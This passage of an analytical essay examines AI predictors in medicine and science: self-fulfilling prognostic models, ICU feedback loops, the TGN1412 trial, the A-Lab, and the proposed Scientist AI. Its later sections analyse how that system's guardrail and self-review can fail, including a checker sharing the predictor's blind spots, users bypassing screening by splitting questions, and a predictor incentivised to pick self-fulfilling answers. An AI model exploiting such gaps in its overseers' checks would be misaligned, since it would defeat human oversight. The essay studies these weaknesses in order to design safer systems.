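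The predictor is formally required to answer do-queries (questions about the effects of interventions) only when the intervention is on its own released answers, such as publishing a forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest training it on interventional statements generated from parts of causal models, which might teach it to answer questions about other interventions, such as giving a drug. They acknowledge that their formal language does not yet include do-statements. Until someone builds and tests the system, it is unclear how well it would answer questions about such interventions.

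Even if the AI answered such questions well, the operator would still have to ask the right one. If the team gives "the patient received the drug" as context, the correct answer is the observational 6.7%. In everyday English, "if the patient gets the drug" could mean either an observation or an intervention, and the team may not notice that it has to choose. One solution is to describe a trial: "If 1,000 such patients were randomly assigned to the drug or no treatment, more would die in the drug group." People could observe whether this is true, and random assignment rules out the confounding.

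The data may also be insufficient to determine an intervention's effect. Bengio and colleagues note that no data can distinguish between some causal models. In their harmless example, a model in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds makes the same predictions as one in which pounds determine kilograms. The difference matters more when the drug explains treated patients' low death rate in one model and unrecorded differences in severity explain it in another.

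Suppose the predictor gives each of these explanations a probability of 50%.

| | The drug explains the difference | Severity explains the difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate if everyone is treated | 6.7% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Death rate if nobody is treated | 16% | 8% | 12% |

An estimate that reflected the uncertainty about the drug's effect would range from 9 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 2 more. But a team that asked only about one patient's risk of death would get 8.3% with the drug and 12% without it. The team could not tell from those two numbers that the drug has a 50% chance of raising the death rate, and would have to ask about that directly.

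If the team had to decide at once and counted only deaths, it should use the drug, because the expected death rate is 8.3% with it and 12% without it. A trial could lower the expected rate further by showing which explanation is right. The rate would then be either 6.7% or 8%, an average of 7.3%, which is ten fewer deaths per 1,000 later patients than using the drug without a trial.

### When an ordinary prediction is enough

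In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue that prediction models can be useful without causal assumptions. Patients may want to know their prognosis even if it doesn't change their treatment, and researchers can use predictions to select participants for trials. Seyedsalehi and colleagues were responding to an article which claimed that any such model "may be futile at best", a claim they call overstated.

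They also argue that an ordinary prediction can guide treatment. If trials have shown that an intervention works on average, clinicians can reasonably offer it to people whose risk is high under current care. Their example is a tool that estimates the one-year risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness. Clinicians can offer high-risk patients further assessment, treatment for substance misuse or help with unstable housing.

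The argument for targeting the people at highest risk is strongest when the intervention adds to usual care and reduces everyone's risk by about the same proportion. If it cuts risk by a fifth, a 30% risk falls by six percentage points and a 5% risk falls by one, so the people at highest risk benefit most. But if it cut the first person's risk by only a twentieth, or 1.5 points, and the second's by half, or 2.5 points, ranking by risk would put them in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues recommend checking how closely risk and benefit are related, and note that closer supervision of people awaiting trial can lead to more violations of release conditions.

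The argument is much weaker for withdrawing care. Some patients may have a low predicted risk because their current treatment works. A clinic that stopped treatment for every patient with a low score would make the same mistake as sending home pneumonia patients who have asthma.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues agree that choosing between treatments requires causal methods, and they warn users not to enter a hypothetical treatment into an ordinary model. They also want developers to state whether a prediction is for patients without treatment, under current care or under some other plan. They therefore disagree with the critics mainly about how many decisions require causal methods.

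van Amsterdam and colleagues, who are more critical of ordinary models, also accept them in some cases. Where it is cheap to do so, they suggest giving a model to randomly chosen groups of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other groups. Such a trial would show whether using the model helps patients, even if its predictions are purely observational.

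## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction based on past records describes what happens when people keep acting as they did before. If an operator changes course because of the prediction, the outcome may change too, so comparing the prediction with the outcome no longer shows whether the change was wise. When a patient with a 30% predicted risk of a heart attack takes a preventive drug and stays well, the drug may have prevented a heart attack, or the patient may have been among the 70% who would have stayed well without it.

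Only some predictions affect what they predict. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. A rain forecast has no effect on the rain, but a forecast that oil will rise by $20 can set off buying that pushes the price even higher. Machine-learning researchers call forecasts like the oil one performative predictions. Most medical predictions are performative, because doctors want them in order to change what happens.

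### The radiotherapy example again

The lung-cancer model that led doctors to withhold radiotherapy from the wrong patients has a second fault that appears only once doctors use it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar hypothetical case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It selects them with a model, built from its own records, that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth. As in the lung-cancer case, the centre therefore stops treating fast-growing tumours, which are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

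The table adds invented numbers for 1,000 patients, half with each type of tumour. It assumes that radiotherapy does not affect the survival of patients with slow-growing tumours.

| Six-month survival | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Actual, when everyone got radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Actual, under the new policy | 60% | 20% | 40% |

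The new policy causes 100 extra deaths within six months, yet the model's AUC, the most common measure of a medical model's performance, improves. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. With only two groups, it is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher prediction and the share of patients who died who had the lower one.

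- Before: ½ × (300/500 + 300/500) = 60%
- After: ½ × (300/400 + 400/600) ≈ 71%

The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the centre has made the worse-off group worse still.

### When a rising score means harm

van Amsterdam and colleagues generalise the example. Let x be the patient's group, Y = 1 the predicted outcome and f(x) its predicted probability. Under the new policy, doctors treat a patient if f(x) is above some threshold. If Y = 1 is desirable, as survival is, the model is harmful to group x when

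P_after(Y = 1 | x) < P_before(Y = 1 | x).

If Y = 1 is undesirable, the inequality reverses. The model is self-fulfilling when AUC_after ≥ AUC_before, which is a narrower, more technical meaning than the usual one. In the example, the prediction of 40% survival did not come true, since only 20% survived, but the model still ranked the two groups correctly.

The analysis assumes two groups of patients, a constant mix of patients, and doctors who used to treat either everyone or no one but now treat only one group. Under these assumptions, a model is harmful exactly when doctors withdraw a treatment from a group it helps or introduce one to a group it harms. If the treatment makes Y = 1 more likely in both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling, because doctors now treat only the group with the higher prediction, which widens the gap between the groups.

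The gap can widen because the first group gained a treatment or because the second group lost one. The AUC rises in both cases, so interpreting it requires knowing what doctors did before.

| Predicted outcome | Previous policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable (doctors now treat those likely to do well) | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Desirable | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
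| Undesirable (doctors now treat those at high risk) | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers much of preventive medicine. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack and half have a 10% risk. A model that tells the two groups apart has an AUC of 66%. The clinic then starts giving the high-risk half a drug that cuts their risk to 10%. The AUC falls to 50%, no better than chance, because the two groups now have the same risk. If the clinic judged the model by its AUC, it would drop the model even though using it to decide whom to treat was preventing two-thirds of the heart attacks in the high-risk group.

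van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated results for many combinations of treatment effects. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme effects, and some raised the AUC by more than ten percentage points. A model's accuracy on past data gave no protection, because whether it does harm depends on the change in treatment. They note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance, which would not reveal this harm. They intend the table for judging models that hospitals have already introduced without a proper trial, and do not recommend it as a test for new ones.

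The past treatment policy also matters for decisions about single patients. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a patient's outcome is the sum of their own condition, the effect of treatment and random noise. The patient's condition contributes 1 and a perfectly calibrated model predicts 2, so past treatment must account for the other 1. If past patients received one unit of treatment on average, each unit raises the outcome by 1, and the patient should be treated. But a doctor who wrongly believes that past patients received one unit less than some reference level will infer that treatment lowers the outcome, and so will not treat a patient they would have treated before seeing the prediction. Telling the doctor about the past policy corrects the mistake.

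### Models that stay calibrated

The radiotherapy model lost its calibration, predicting 40% survival for a group of patients in which only 20% survived. Checking calibration as well as the AUC would have shown that something had changed. The second main result of van Amsterdam and colleagues is that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes.

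The proof, in the preprint by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), rests on one equation. For each group, the change in the probability of the outcome is

P_after(Y = 1 | x) − P_before(Y = 1 | x) = (change in treatment) × (effect of treatment).

If the two groups have different predictions, a calibrated model gives each group its true probability of the outcome. If the model is calibrated in both periods, each group's probability must therefore be the same in both. This means that, for each group, either doctors treat patients as before or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

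The published proof assumes a feature with only two values and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Part of the result holds without these assumptions. Suppose a model uses any number of features, doctors follow any policy, and each prediction is as common after the policy change as before. If the model is calibrated both before and after the change, average survival equals the average prediction both times. The average prediction hasn't changed, so average survival hasn't either. A calibrated model that improves average survival must therefore lose some calibration.

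If calibration is only approximate, the conclusion is weaker. If the average prediction is within one percentage point of average survival in both periods, survival could still have changed by two points, or 20 deaths per 1,000 patients.

The result is also less reassuring for individual patients. Suppose a model predicts 40% survival for 200 patients. Treatment raises the chance of survival from 30% to 50% for half of them and lowers it from 50% to 30% for the other half. If doctors stop treating all 200, average survival stays at 40% and the model stays calibrated. But the first half can expect 20 more deaths and the second half 20 fewer. This can happen when the model has no data on what distinguishes the two halves. With more than two groups, it can also happen when the model has the data but gives both halves the same prediction.

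Even the result about averages can fail if the mix of patients changes. A harmful policy might go unnoticed because healthier patients start arriving at the hospital, which brings survival back to the predicted level.

van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which stays calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions. This goes too far, because it considers only the predicted outcome. The medical centre wanted to spare patients the side effects of radiotherapy. If it had stopped treating patients with slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, and 500 patients would have avoided a treatment that did not prolong their lives.

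The theorem also applies only to a single, unchanged model. Suppose the centre notices the poor calibration and retrains the model on its new records. The new model predicts 60% and 20%, which is correct under the current policy, and it has the higher AUC of 71%. The centre sees even less reason to treat fast-growing tumours. The new model will be calibrated before and after its introduction and will indeed have changed nothing, but the extra deaths will continue.

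### Feedback loops in intensive care

Balcarcel and colleagues describe how retraining could reinforce a self-fulfilling prediction in intensive care. In their example, a hospital does not offer ECMO to patients with severe lung failure whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. ECMO uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant. From 2020 to 2025, the hospital denies such patients ECMO, and more of them die. When the hospital retrains the model on records from those years, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer gives these patients the treatment.

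The original 9% may already have been the wrong number to use. If half of these patients used to get ECMO, and 18% survived with it and none without it, then 9% was the survival rate for both groups combined, and the chance of survival with ECMO was well above the hospital's limit.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe the opposite loop, in which a model's success makes it look inaccurate. For example, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The model then seems to have overestimated the risk, so doctors may lose trust in it and stop using it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If they usually do, an apparent drop in accuracy may mean that the model is working.

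Both examples and the radiotherapy case are hypothetical, and neither paper measures such a loop in a real hospital. Doctors do use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly, but this doesn't show that patients have died as a result.

Existing results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful use might partly explain poor scores such as those of a widely used sepsis model in an outside test. Suppose 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, the model flags 70 of them, and treatment prevents it in 55 of the 70. Of the 45 who still develop sepsis, the model missed 30, or 67%, although it had flagged most of those at risk. Treatment is very unlikely to work that well, so this is probably not the main reason for the model's poor scores, but a smaller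 effect could still make the model look worse than it is.

### Compounds that nobody tests

Drug research can create a similar loop, although a compound's toxicity does not depend on what anyone predicts. A team that drops a compound because it is predicted to be toxic never finds out whether the prediction was right.

Suppose the team's predictor has data on ten compounds from a chemical family, two of them toxic, and gives each of the family's other 200 compounds a 20% chance of being toxic. The team drops every compound with a predicted chance above 15%. In fact, only 5% of the 200 are toxic, so the team has given up 190 safe compounds. It tests 800 compounds from other families, each given a 5% chance, and 40 turn out to be toxic, so the predictor looks perfectly calibrated in the team's records. Retraining on these records will not correct the 20% estimate, because they contain no new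 data on the family.

This could easily happen by chance. If 5% of a family's compounds are toxic, there is about a one-in-twelve chance that at least two of the first ten will be. A Bayesian predictor would moderate the 20% estimate using data from other families, but some families' estimates would still exceed the limit by chance.

Testing would expose the opposite error. If the predictor had rated a family at 5% when the true rate was 20%, the team would have tested 200 of its compounds and found about 40 toxic ones instead of 10. Over time, the team's data will therefore correct false reassurance much better than false alarms. This makes the predictor safer for patients, but it may also make the team too pessimistic about unfamiliar chemistry.

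The team can break the loop by testing a random sample of the compounds it would otherwise drop. In a sample of 20 from the rejected family, the chance of finding at most one toxic compound is 74% if the true toxicity rate is 5%, but only 7% if the rate is 20%. The tests cost money and will usually confirm that most rejections were sensible, so a team under pressure will be tempted to skip them.

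Whether a prediction can change its own outcome also depends on what the question asks. The team's decisions can affect whether a compound becomes an approved drug, but not whether it is toxic to the liver. If the predicted chance of approval is low, the company may drop the compound, which makes the prediction come true. If the company's records list every dropped compound as a failure, a predictor trained on them may learn its own past forecasts as if they were facts about chemistry.

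### What the Scientist AI's designers propose

Fornasiere and colleagues point out that there are risks whether or not a predictor takes the effects of its answers into account. It will make systematic errors if it ignores them, but if it considers them, it may have an incentive to choose answers that change the world in ways that make those answers come true.

The proposed solution is to ask only counterfactual questions during training. For various values of q, the predictor estimates how likely an event would be if the predictor answered q, even though its actual answer might be different. Training never rewards it for choosing the q that comes true.

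Bengio and colleagues formalise this by treating each released answer as an intervention whose effects never feed back into the current round of training. The posterior is therefore well defined, even when releasing an answer would change the outcome. The difficulty arises only when the scaffold (the code around the predictor) has to choose which number to release. Ideally, the released answer q should satisfy

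q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

meaning that q is still the predictor's answer once it accounts for the effect of releasing q. There may be several such answers or none.

Suppose a drug company funds clinical trials of a compound only if the predicted chance of approval is at least 10%. If the company funds the trials, the chance is 30%. If it drops the compound, the chance is 1%, because a rival might buy it. A prediction of either 30% or 1% would be correct once the company acted on it, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

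The two papers suggest different ways to choose. Fornasiere and colleagues mention picking without regard to the consequences, for instance by taking the answer that commits least about the future. This would presumably be 30%, because it is closer to even odds. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria, which may include preferring the answer with the lower predicted risk of harm. If the criterion counted only injuries from the drug, it would favour 1%, because a drug that the company drops injures nobody, but it would ignore the patients the drug could have helped. An audit would at least reveal this choice, but someone would still have to decide whose interests count.

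In other cases, no prediction stays correct once people act on it. Suppose a trial has a 10% risk of a fatal liver injury, and weekly blood tests would cut this to 1%. The team will add the tests only if the predicted risk is at least 8%. If the AI predicts 10%, the team adds the tests and the true risk is 1%. If it predicts 1%, the team doesn't add them and the true risk is 10%.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can then release the answer closest to being self-consistent. Here that is a number just below 8%, which is slightly more than two points too low, while 8% would be seven points too high. But releasing the more accurate answer leaves the patients without blood tests.

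The guardrail might not prevent this, because it compares the risk from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. If the team would also skip the tests when it gets no answer, the risk is 10% either way, and the answer passes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding carries its own risk need separate analysis. Their rules would allow a criterion that put safety ahead of accuracy, but the system would then release a number that was wrong by its own estimate.

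The team can avoid the dilemma by asking for the risk both with and without weekly tests. The answers, 1% and 10% respectively, stay correct whether or not the team orders the tests. This approach requires a predictor that can forecast the effects of interventions such as blood tests, and LawZero has not yet demonstrated one.

It is also unclear how well a predictor could forecast the effects of its own answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to their counterfactual questions "remains an open problem". Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Testing would be needed to show whether what a predictor learns from such situations applies to a drug company's decisions.

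The ban on feedback also does not prevent loops that run through later datasets. Bengio and colleagues allow the observed consequences of released answers into the data for a later training run, as ordinary records. If those records showed that a hospital had denied patients ECMO, a good causal predictor would keep its earlier estimate of ECMO's effectiveness, with the same uncertainty, rather than conclude that ECMO never works. But its estimates could not reflect an improvement in ECMO, or the safety of a rejected family of compounds, until someone tried them.

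## Chaining predictions into experiments

A new experiment usually takes more than one prediction. A team that wants to test a compound may ask how to make it, how pure the batch will be, what dose to give and which side effects to expect, using each answer to frame the next question. Even if every answer is sound, the experiment can still be a bad idea, because the team never asked about the experiment as a whole.

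### How errors accumulate

Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the predictor correctly gives each a 95% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed depends on how the failures relate to each other.

| Relation between failures | Chance that all ten steps succeed | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| All failures have the same cause | 95% | All ten steps fail |
| Failures are independent | 60% | Usually one step fails, sometimes more |
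| Failures never occur together | 50% | Exactly one step fails |

The middle figure is 0.95¹⁰, and the last is 1 − 10 × 0.05. The expected number of failed steps is 0.5 in every row, so the ten separate probabilities don't show which row applies. The team can find out by asking for the probability that the whole plan succeeds.

The first row has a drawback when the steps are conclusions instead of physical operations. Ten wrong conclusions with the same cause tend to agree with each other, so the team sees no contradiction that would reveal the error.

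Repeating an experiment raises the chance of at least one accident, just as adding steps to a plan raises the chance that at least one step fails. If each run has a 1% risk of an accident, 200 independent runs have an 87% chance of at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A guardrail that allows any run with a predicted risk below 2% would allow all 200. To keep the risk of the whole series at 1%, each run's risk would have to be about 1 in 20,000, and checking a predicted risk that small against outcomes would take a very large number of runs.

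Runs of the same experiment are rarely independent, given what the team knows at the start. Suppose the risk per run is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The average is 1%, but the chance of at least one accident in 200 runs is 65%, compared with 87% if the runs were independent. After 100 runs without an accident, the lower risk is more likely, and the predicted risk for the next run falls to just under 0.5%, provided that later runs resemble the earlier ones.

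### Using the results of earlier steps

The probability that a whole plan succeeds is

P(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁),

where Aₖ means that step k goes as planned. Each factor assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. This is the right assumption for planning, but once a step is finished, the team should replace it with the actual result. It is easy to forget this when the predictions are already written into the plan and the result looks near enough.

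For example, a team plans to make a new material and test whether it conducts electricity. The predictor gives an 80% chance that it does. The team makes a sample that is mostly the right material. Suppose 40% of such samples contain enough by-product to prevent a positive result three times out of four, even when the material conducts. The chance of a positive result is then 0.80 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25), or 56%.

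A team that assumes the sample is pure will then make a larger error by taking a negative test as proof that the material doesn't conduct. The test is negative in 44% of cases, including the 24% in which the material conducts but the by-product hides it. After a negative test, the material is therefore still 55% likely to be a conductor (24/44). If the team uses its mistaken conclusion as context for the next question, the predictor's answer will follow correctly from a false premise.

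### When the checker shares the mistake

Asking the predictor to review the plan can catch slips, such as an arithmetic error or a forgotten step. It works much less well if the predictor helped write the plan and a gap in its own knowledge caused the problem.

Suppose 2% of proposed experiments are dangerous. An independent reviewer who catches nine in ten of them would reduce this to 0.2%. Now suppose the reviewer is the predictor that was used to propose the experiments, and that 80% of the dangerous proposals were made because it fails to predict the hazard. It misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so the review removes only 18% of the dangerous proposals, and the rate falls from 2% to about 1.6%.

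Fornasiere and colleagues divide the Scientist AI into a generator, which produces hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities to them. They argue that it doesn't matter if the generator sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator is neutral. They also suggest that another instance of the same system could filter out harmful queries by estimating how likely answering them is to cause harm.

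These arrangements protect against bias in the generator and bad intentions in the user, but they do little about gaps in the generator's knowledge, because a second instance with the same training has the same gaps. An outside toxicologist who knows less overall may still be the better reviewer if her gaps are different.

### The Scientist AI's research cycle

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a research cycle in which the system samples experiments likely to be informative, a guardrail screens them for harm, and people carry them out. The results become data for better predictions.

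"Informative" has a standard mathematical meaning, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is right. For two theories, this is

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each theory's prediction),

with the theories weighted by their probabilities. For a yes-or-no result with probability p, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), measured in bits. A gain of one bit would settle the choice between two equally likely theories. The table compares three experiments under two such theories.

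| Experiment | Chance of "yes" under theory 1 | Chance of "yes" under theory 2 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 10% | 12% | 0.0007 bits |
| Very noisy measurement | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| New conditions | 5% | 95% | 0.71 bits |

The second and third experiments both have a 50% chance of a "yes", but only the third is worth running. Its result is uncertain because the theories disagree, and they can still disagree because nobody has collected data under the experiment's conditions. The most informative experiments will therefore often be those with the least certain predictions.

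The same lack of data makes it hard to know whether the experiment is safe. If the predictor's theories disagree about the risk of harm, averaging them will raise the predicted risk, and the guardrail may stop the experiment. The more worrying case is when the theories disagree about the team's question but all predict that the experiment is safe, because none includes the way it could go wrong. The system would then recommend the experiment, and the guardrail would allow it.

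The team can also bypass the guardrail without meaning to. It might ask only harmless questions about solubility, dose and timing, then use the answers to design an experiment. The guardrail would then never assess the experiment as a whole. The team might also get approval for one design and then double the batch or shorten the time between runs. Or it might treat approval of one run as approval of 200.

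Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that informative experiments can be harmful. The Scientist AI has no drive to run them, but its users do, and they work under deadlines and budgets. The safety of the cycle therefore depends heavily on whether the people running an experiment examine it as a whole. In a drug trial in London, several groups of qualified people failed to do so.

### The TGN1412 trial

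On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody made for the German company TeGenero. Parexel, a contract research company, ran the trial in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the drug and two received a placebo.

The antibody TGN1412 stimulates T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to their CD28 receptors. In animals, it and similar antibodies had mainly activated regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system, and caused no detectable inflammation.

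TeGenero derived the starting dose from tests on monkeys.

| Step in the calculation | Dose per kilogram of body weight |
|---|---|
| Dose with no observed harm in monkeys | 50 mg |
| Equivalent human dose | 16 mg |
| After the usual tenfold safety factor | 1.6 mg |
| After raising the safety factor to 160 (the dose used) | 0.1 mg |

Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, notes that this calculation did not adjust for differences between monkeys and humans in drug exposure or potency. She prefers to start from the lowest dose likely to have any effect, and shows what that would have meant for TGN1412.

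A man weighing 70 kg would receive 7 mg. In 2.5 litres of plasma, this gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre, of which about 0.9 binds to receptors. The antibody occupies half its receptors when the unbound concentration is 1.88, so the share occupied is

17.8 / (17.8 + 1.88) ≈ 90%.

The official inquiry calculated a similar 86% to 91%. The experiments in *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later put the share of receptors occupied at about 45% to 80%. Both ranges are high for a drug that switches cells on. Sims suggests that less than 10% might have been appropriate, which corresponds to a dose of about 0.001 mg per kilogram. She also used laboratory results for the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was developed. The mouse antibody made human T cells multiply at a concentration that corresponds to about 0.003 mg per kilogram, although nobody knew how the two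 antibodies compared in potency. The men's dose was 30 to 100 times higher than these estimates.

Sims made these calculations after the trial, but the T-cell results dated from 2003. American guidance from July 2005 also included a final step in which developers adjust the starting dose for the drug's pharmacological activity.

Staff infused the first volunteer at 8:00 and another every ten minutes after that. The sixth man to get the drug received it at 9:00. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. The first headache therefore could not have begun before about 8:50, when the fifth man was receiving the drug.

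All six had a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of proteins that cause inflammation. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill, with injured lungs and failing kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, some with long-term consequences. The protocol required an outside laboratory to analyse the blood samples taken eight hours after infusion, so the doctors didn't have those results while the men were deteriorating.

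The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter sent to the ethics committee before the trial, on TeGenero's notepaper, in which an immunologist described the risk of a cytokine reaction as "low, although it cannot be completely excluded". Neither the ethics committee nor the medical assessor at the MHRA, the British drug regulator, questioned the plan to dose eight volunteers within two hours.

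### Which part was prediction and which was procedure

The MHRA attributed the adverse incidents in the TGN1412 trial to an effect in humans that "apparently adequate" testing had not predicted, according to its conclusions as reproduced in AnimalResearch.info's *Investigations into adverse incidents during clinical trials of TGN1412*. The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* pointed out that the regulator did not comment in its first report on whether testing one volunteer at a time would have been more prudent.

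The prediction was certainly wrong. Its steps, including the monkey tests, the conversion to a human dose and the safety factor, all relied on the assumption that monkeys were a good guide to humans. The safety factor of 160 looked generous because it was sixteen times the usual one, and it would have been generous if humans had been only slightly more sensitive than monkeys. After the trial, a British laboratory repeated the monkey tests and the tests on human blood cells for the official inquiry and got the same reassuring results, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

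TeGenero could have known some of this. CD28 is present on most T cells, so a drug targeting it would not be expected to act selectively on the regulatory ones, and the evidence that this drug did came from rodents. The Royal Statistical Society suggests that failing to explore this unexpected selectivity may have been the root cause of the disaster.

The ten-minute interval between doses was a procedural choice, and lengthening it would not have required a better prediction. If staff had waited two hours after the first dose, they would probably have seen the first man's reaction in time to spare the other five. When a drug might harm everyone who takes it, treating one person first avoids most of the expected harm, as in the earlier example of the 100-person trial, and that seems worth a delay of a few hours.

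The need for caution was also known before the trial. The Royal Statistical Society cites a 2005 textbook on the importance of leaving enough time between volunteers. Given what people could have known, the short interval is the clearer operator error. The sponsor, the research company, the regulator and the ethics committee shared in it, since they had all accepted the protocol.

After the TGN1412 trial, people interviewed on the radio stressed how rarely first-in-human trials caused serious harm. The Royal Statistical Society notes that this record came mainly from chemical drugs. TGN1412 is a monoclonal antibody, and the MHRA's review found 40 first-in-human trials of monoclonal antibodies since May 2004. Even if none had caused serious harm, this would have been consistent with a risk of up to about 7% per trial.

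### How the rules changed

From May 2006, the MHRA required additional expert advice before approving first-in-human trials of monoclonal antibodies, or of other molecules that target the immune system in a new way. The official inquiry, chaired by Gordon Duff, recommended that in higher-risk trials only one person should get the first dose, with enough time for reactions to develop before anyone else received the drug (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). Its final report also called for a broader approach to calculating doses (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*).

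The Royal Statistical Society wanted every protocol to justify its interval between volunteers and to state how long safety-related laboratory results would take. The interval is useful only if it is long enough for those results to come back.

A European guideline followed in 2007. Regulators revised it in 2017, after a volunteer died in a French trial of a different drug in 2016, and the new version took effect in February 2018, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. The European Medicines Agency's *Strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early clinical trials* says the guideline emphasises defining the uncertainty about a medicine at each step of its development.

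A safe first dose doesn't establish what the next dose should be. Sims points out that later doses must eventually reach the range in which the drug acts. She recommends using the first volunteers' results to refine the model and adjust later doses, instead of keeping to the schedule calculated from animal data.

### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic powders, chains predictions with much less human involvement. It starts with materials that computer calculations predict to be stable. One machine-learning model proposes up to five recipes for each material, based on published recipes for similar ones, and another proposes a temperature. Robots mix and heat the ingredients and take an X-ray diffraction pattern of the product. Further models identify what the product contains. If the target makes up half of the product or less, the system tries new recipes until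 one yields more than half or there are none left to try.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei et al., 2023) claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. A 2024 critique disputed both the identification of the compounds and their novelty.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later responded in *Author Correction* that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also re-examined the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63%, down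 from 71%.

Confirming 36 out of 40 is a respectable result for automatic identification, but the method was open to the kind of shared error described above. The A-Lab had no experimental X-ray patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from the computed structures, with some corrections. It therefore relied partly on the same calculations to choose a target and to decide whether the robots had made it. In the four inconclusive cases, the target's pattern was too similar to those of other known substances.

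The A-Lab stopped once it concluded that a recipe had worked, so if that conclusion was wrong, its own loop gave it no further chance to discover the error. If it wrongly concluded that a recipe had failed, it would usually try another. It also used the reactions it had observed to infer the products of untested recipes and skip them, which could shrink the search by up to 80%. But if it misidentified a substance in one experiment, it could rule out later recipes because of that error.

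Even a sample correctly counted as a success could mislead the next user. The target only had to be the main component, and many of the 36 samples also contained prominent by-products. Anyone testing a sample's properties would need a prediction for that mixture instead of the pure material.

The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets. Szymanski and colleagues attribute three of these failures to errors in the computed stability, the first prediction in the chain, so better recipes would not have prevented them.

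### When faster experiments are safer

But the A-Lab also provides evidence that chained predictions are less dangerous when experiments follow each other quickly. Only 30% of its 353 recipes worked, yet it made 63% of its targets, because it could quickly try another recipe when one failed. It learned from its results and found better recipes for nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced none of the target.

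Frequent testing can remove most of the compounding of errors in a long plan. Suppose a team carries out ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success. If it tests only at the end and has to start again after any failure, all ten steps will succeed in about 11% of attempts, and the team will need an average of 93 steps to finish. If it tests after each step and repeats only the ones that fail, it will need an average of 12.5 steps. A slow, cautious laboratory that tests rarely could therefore spend longer working from a false assumption than a fast one that tests often.

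This argument holds only if failures do little harm, can be reversed and are observable. A bad batch of powder does little harm, and the laboratory can throw it away and start again. But the A-Lab could not observe its failures on the four inconclusive compounds, and it took outside criticism and a re-examination by hand to find them. The TGN1412 reaction was easy to observe within two hours, but it was harmful and irreversible.

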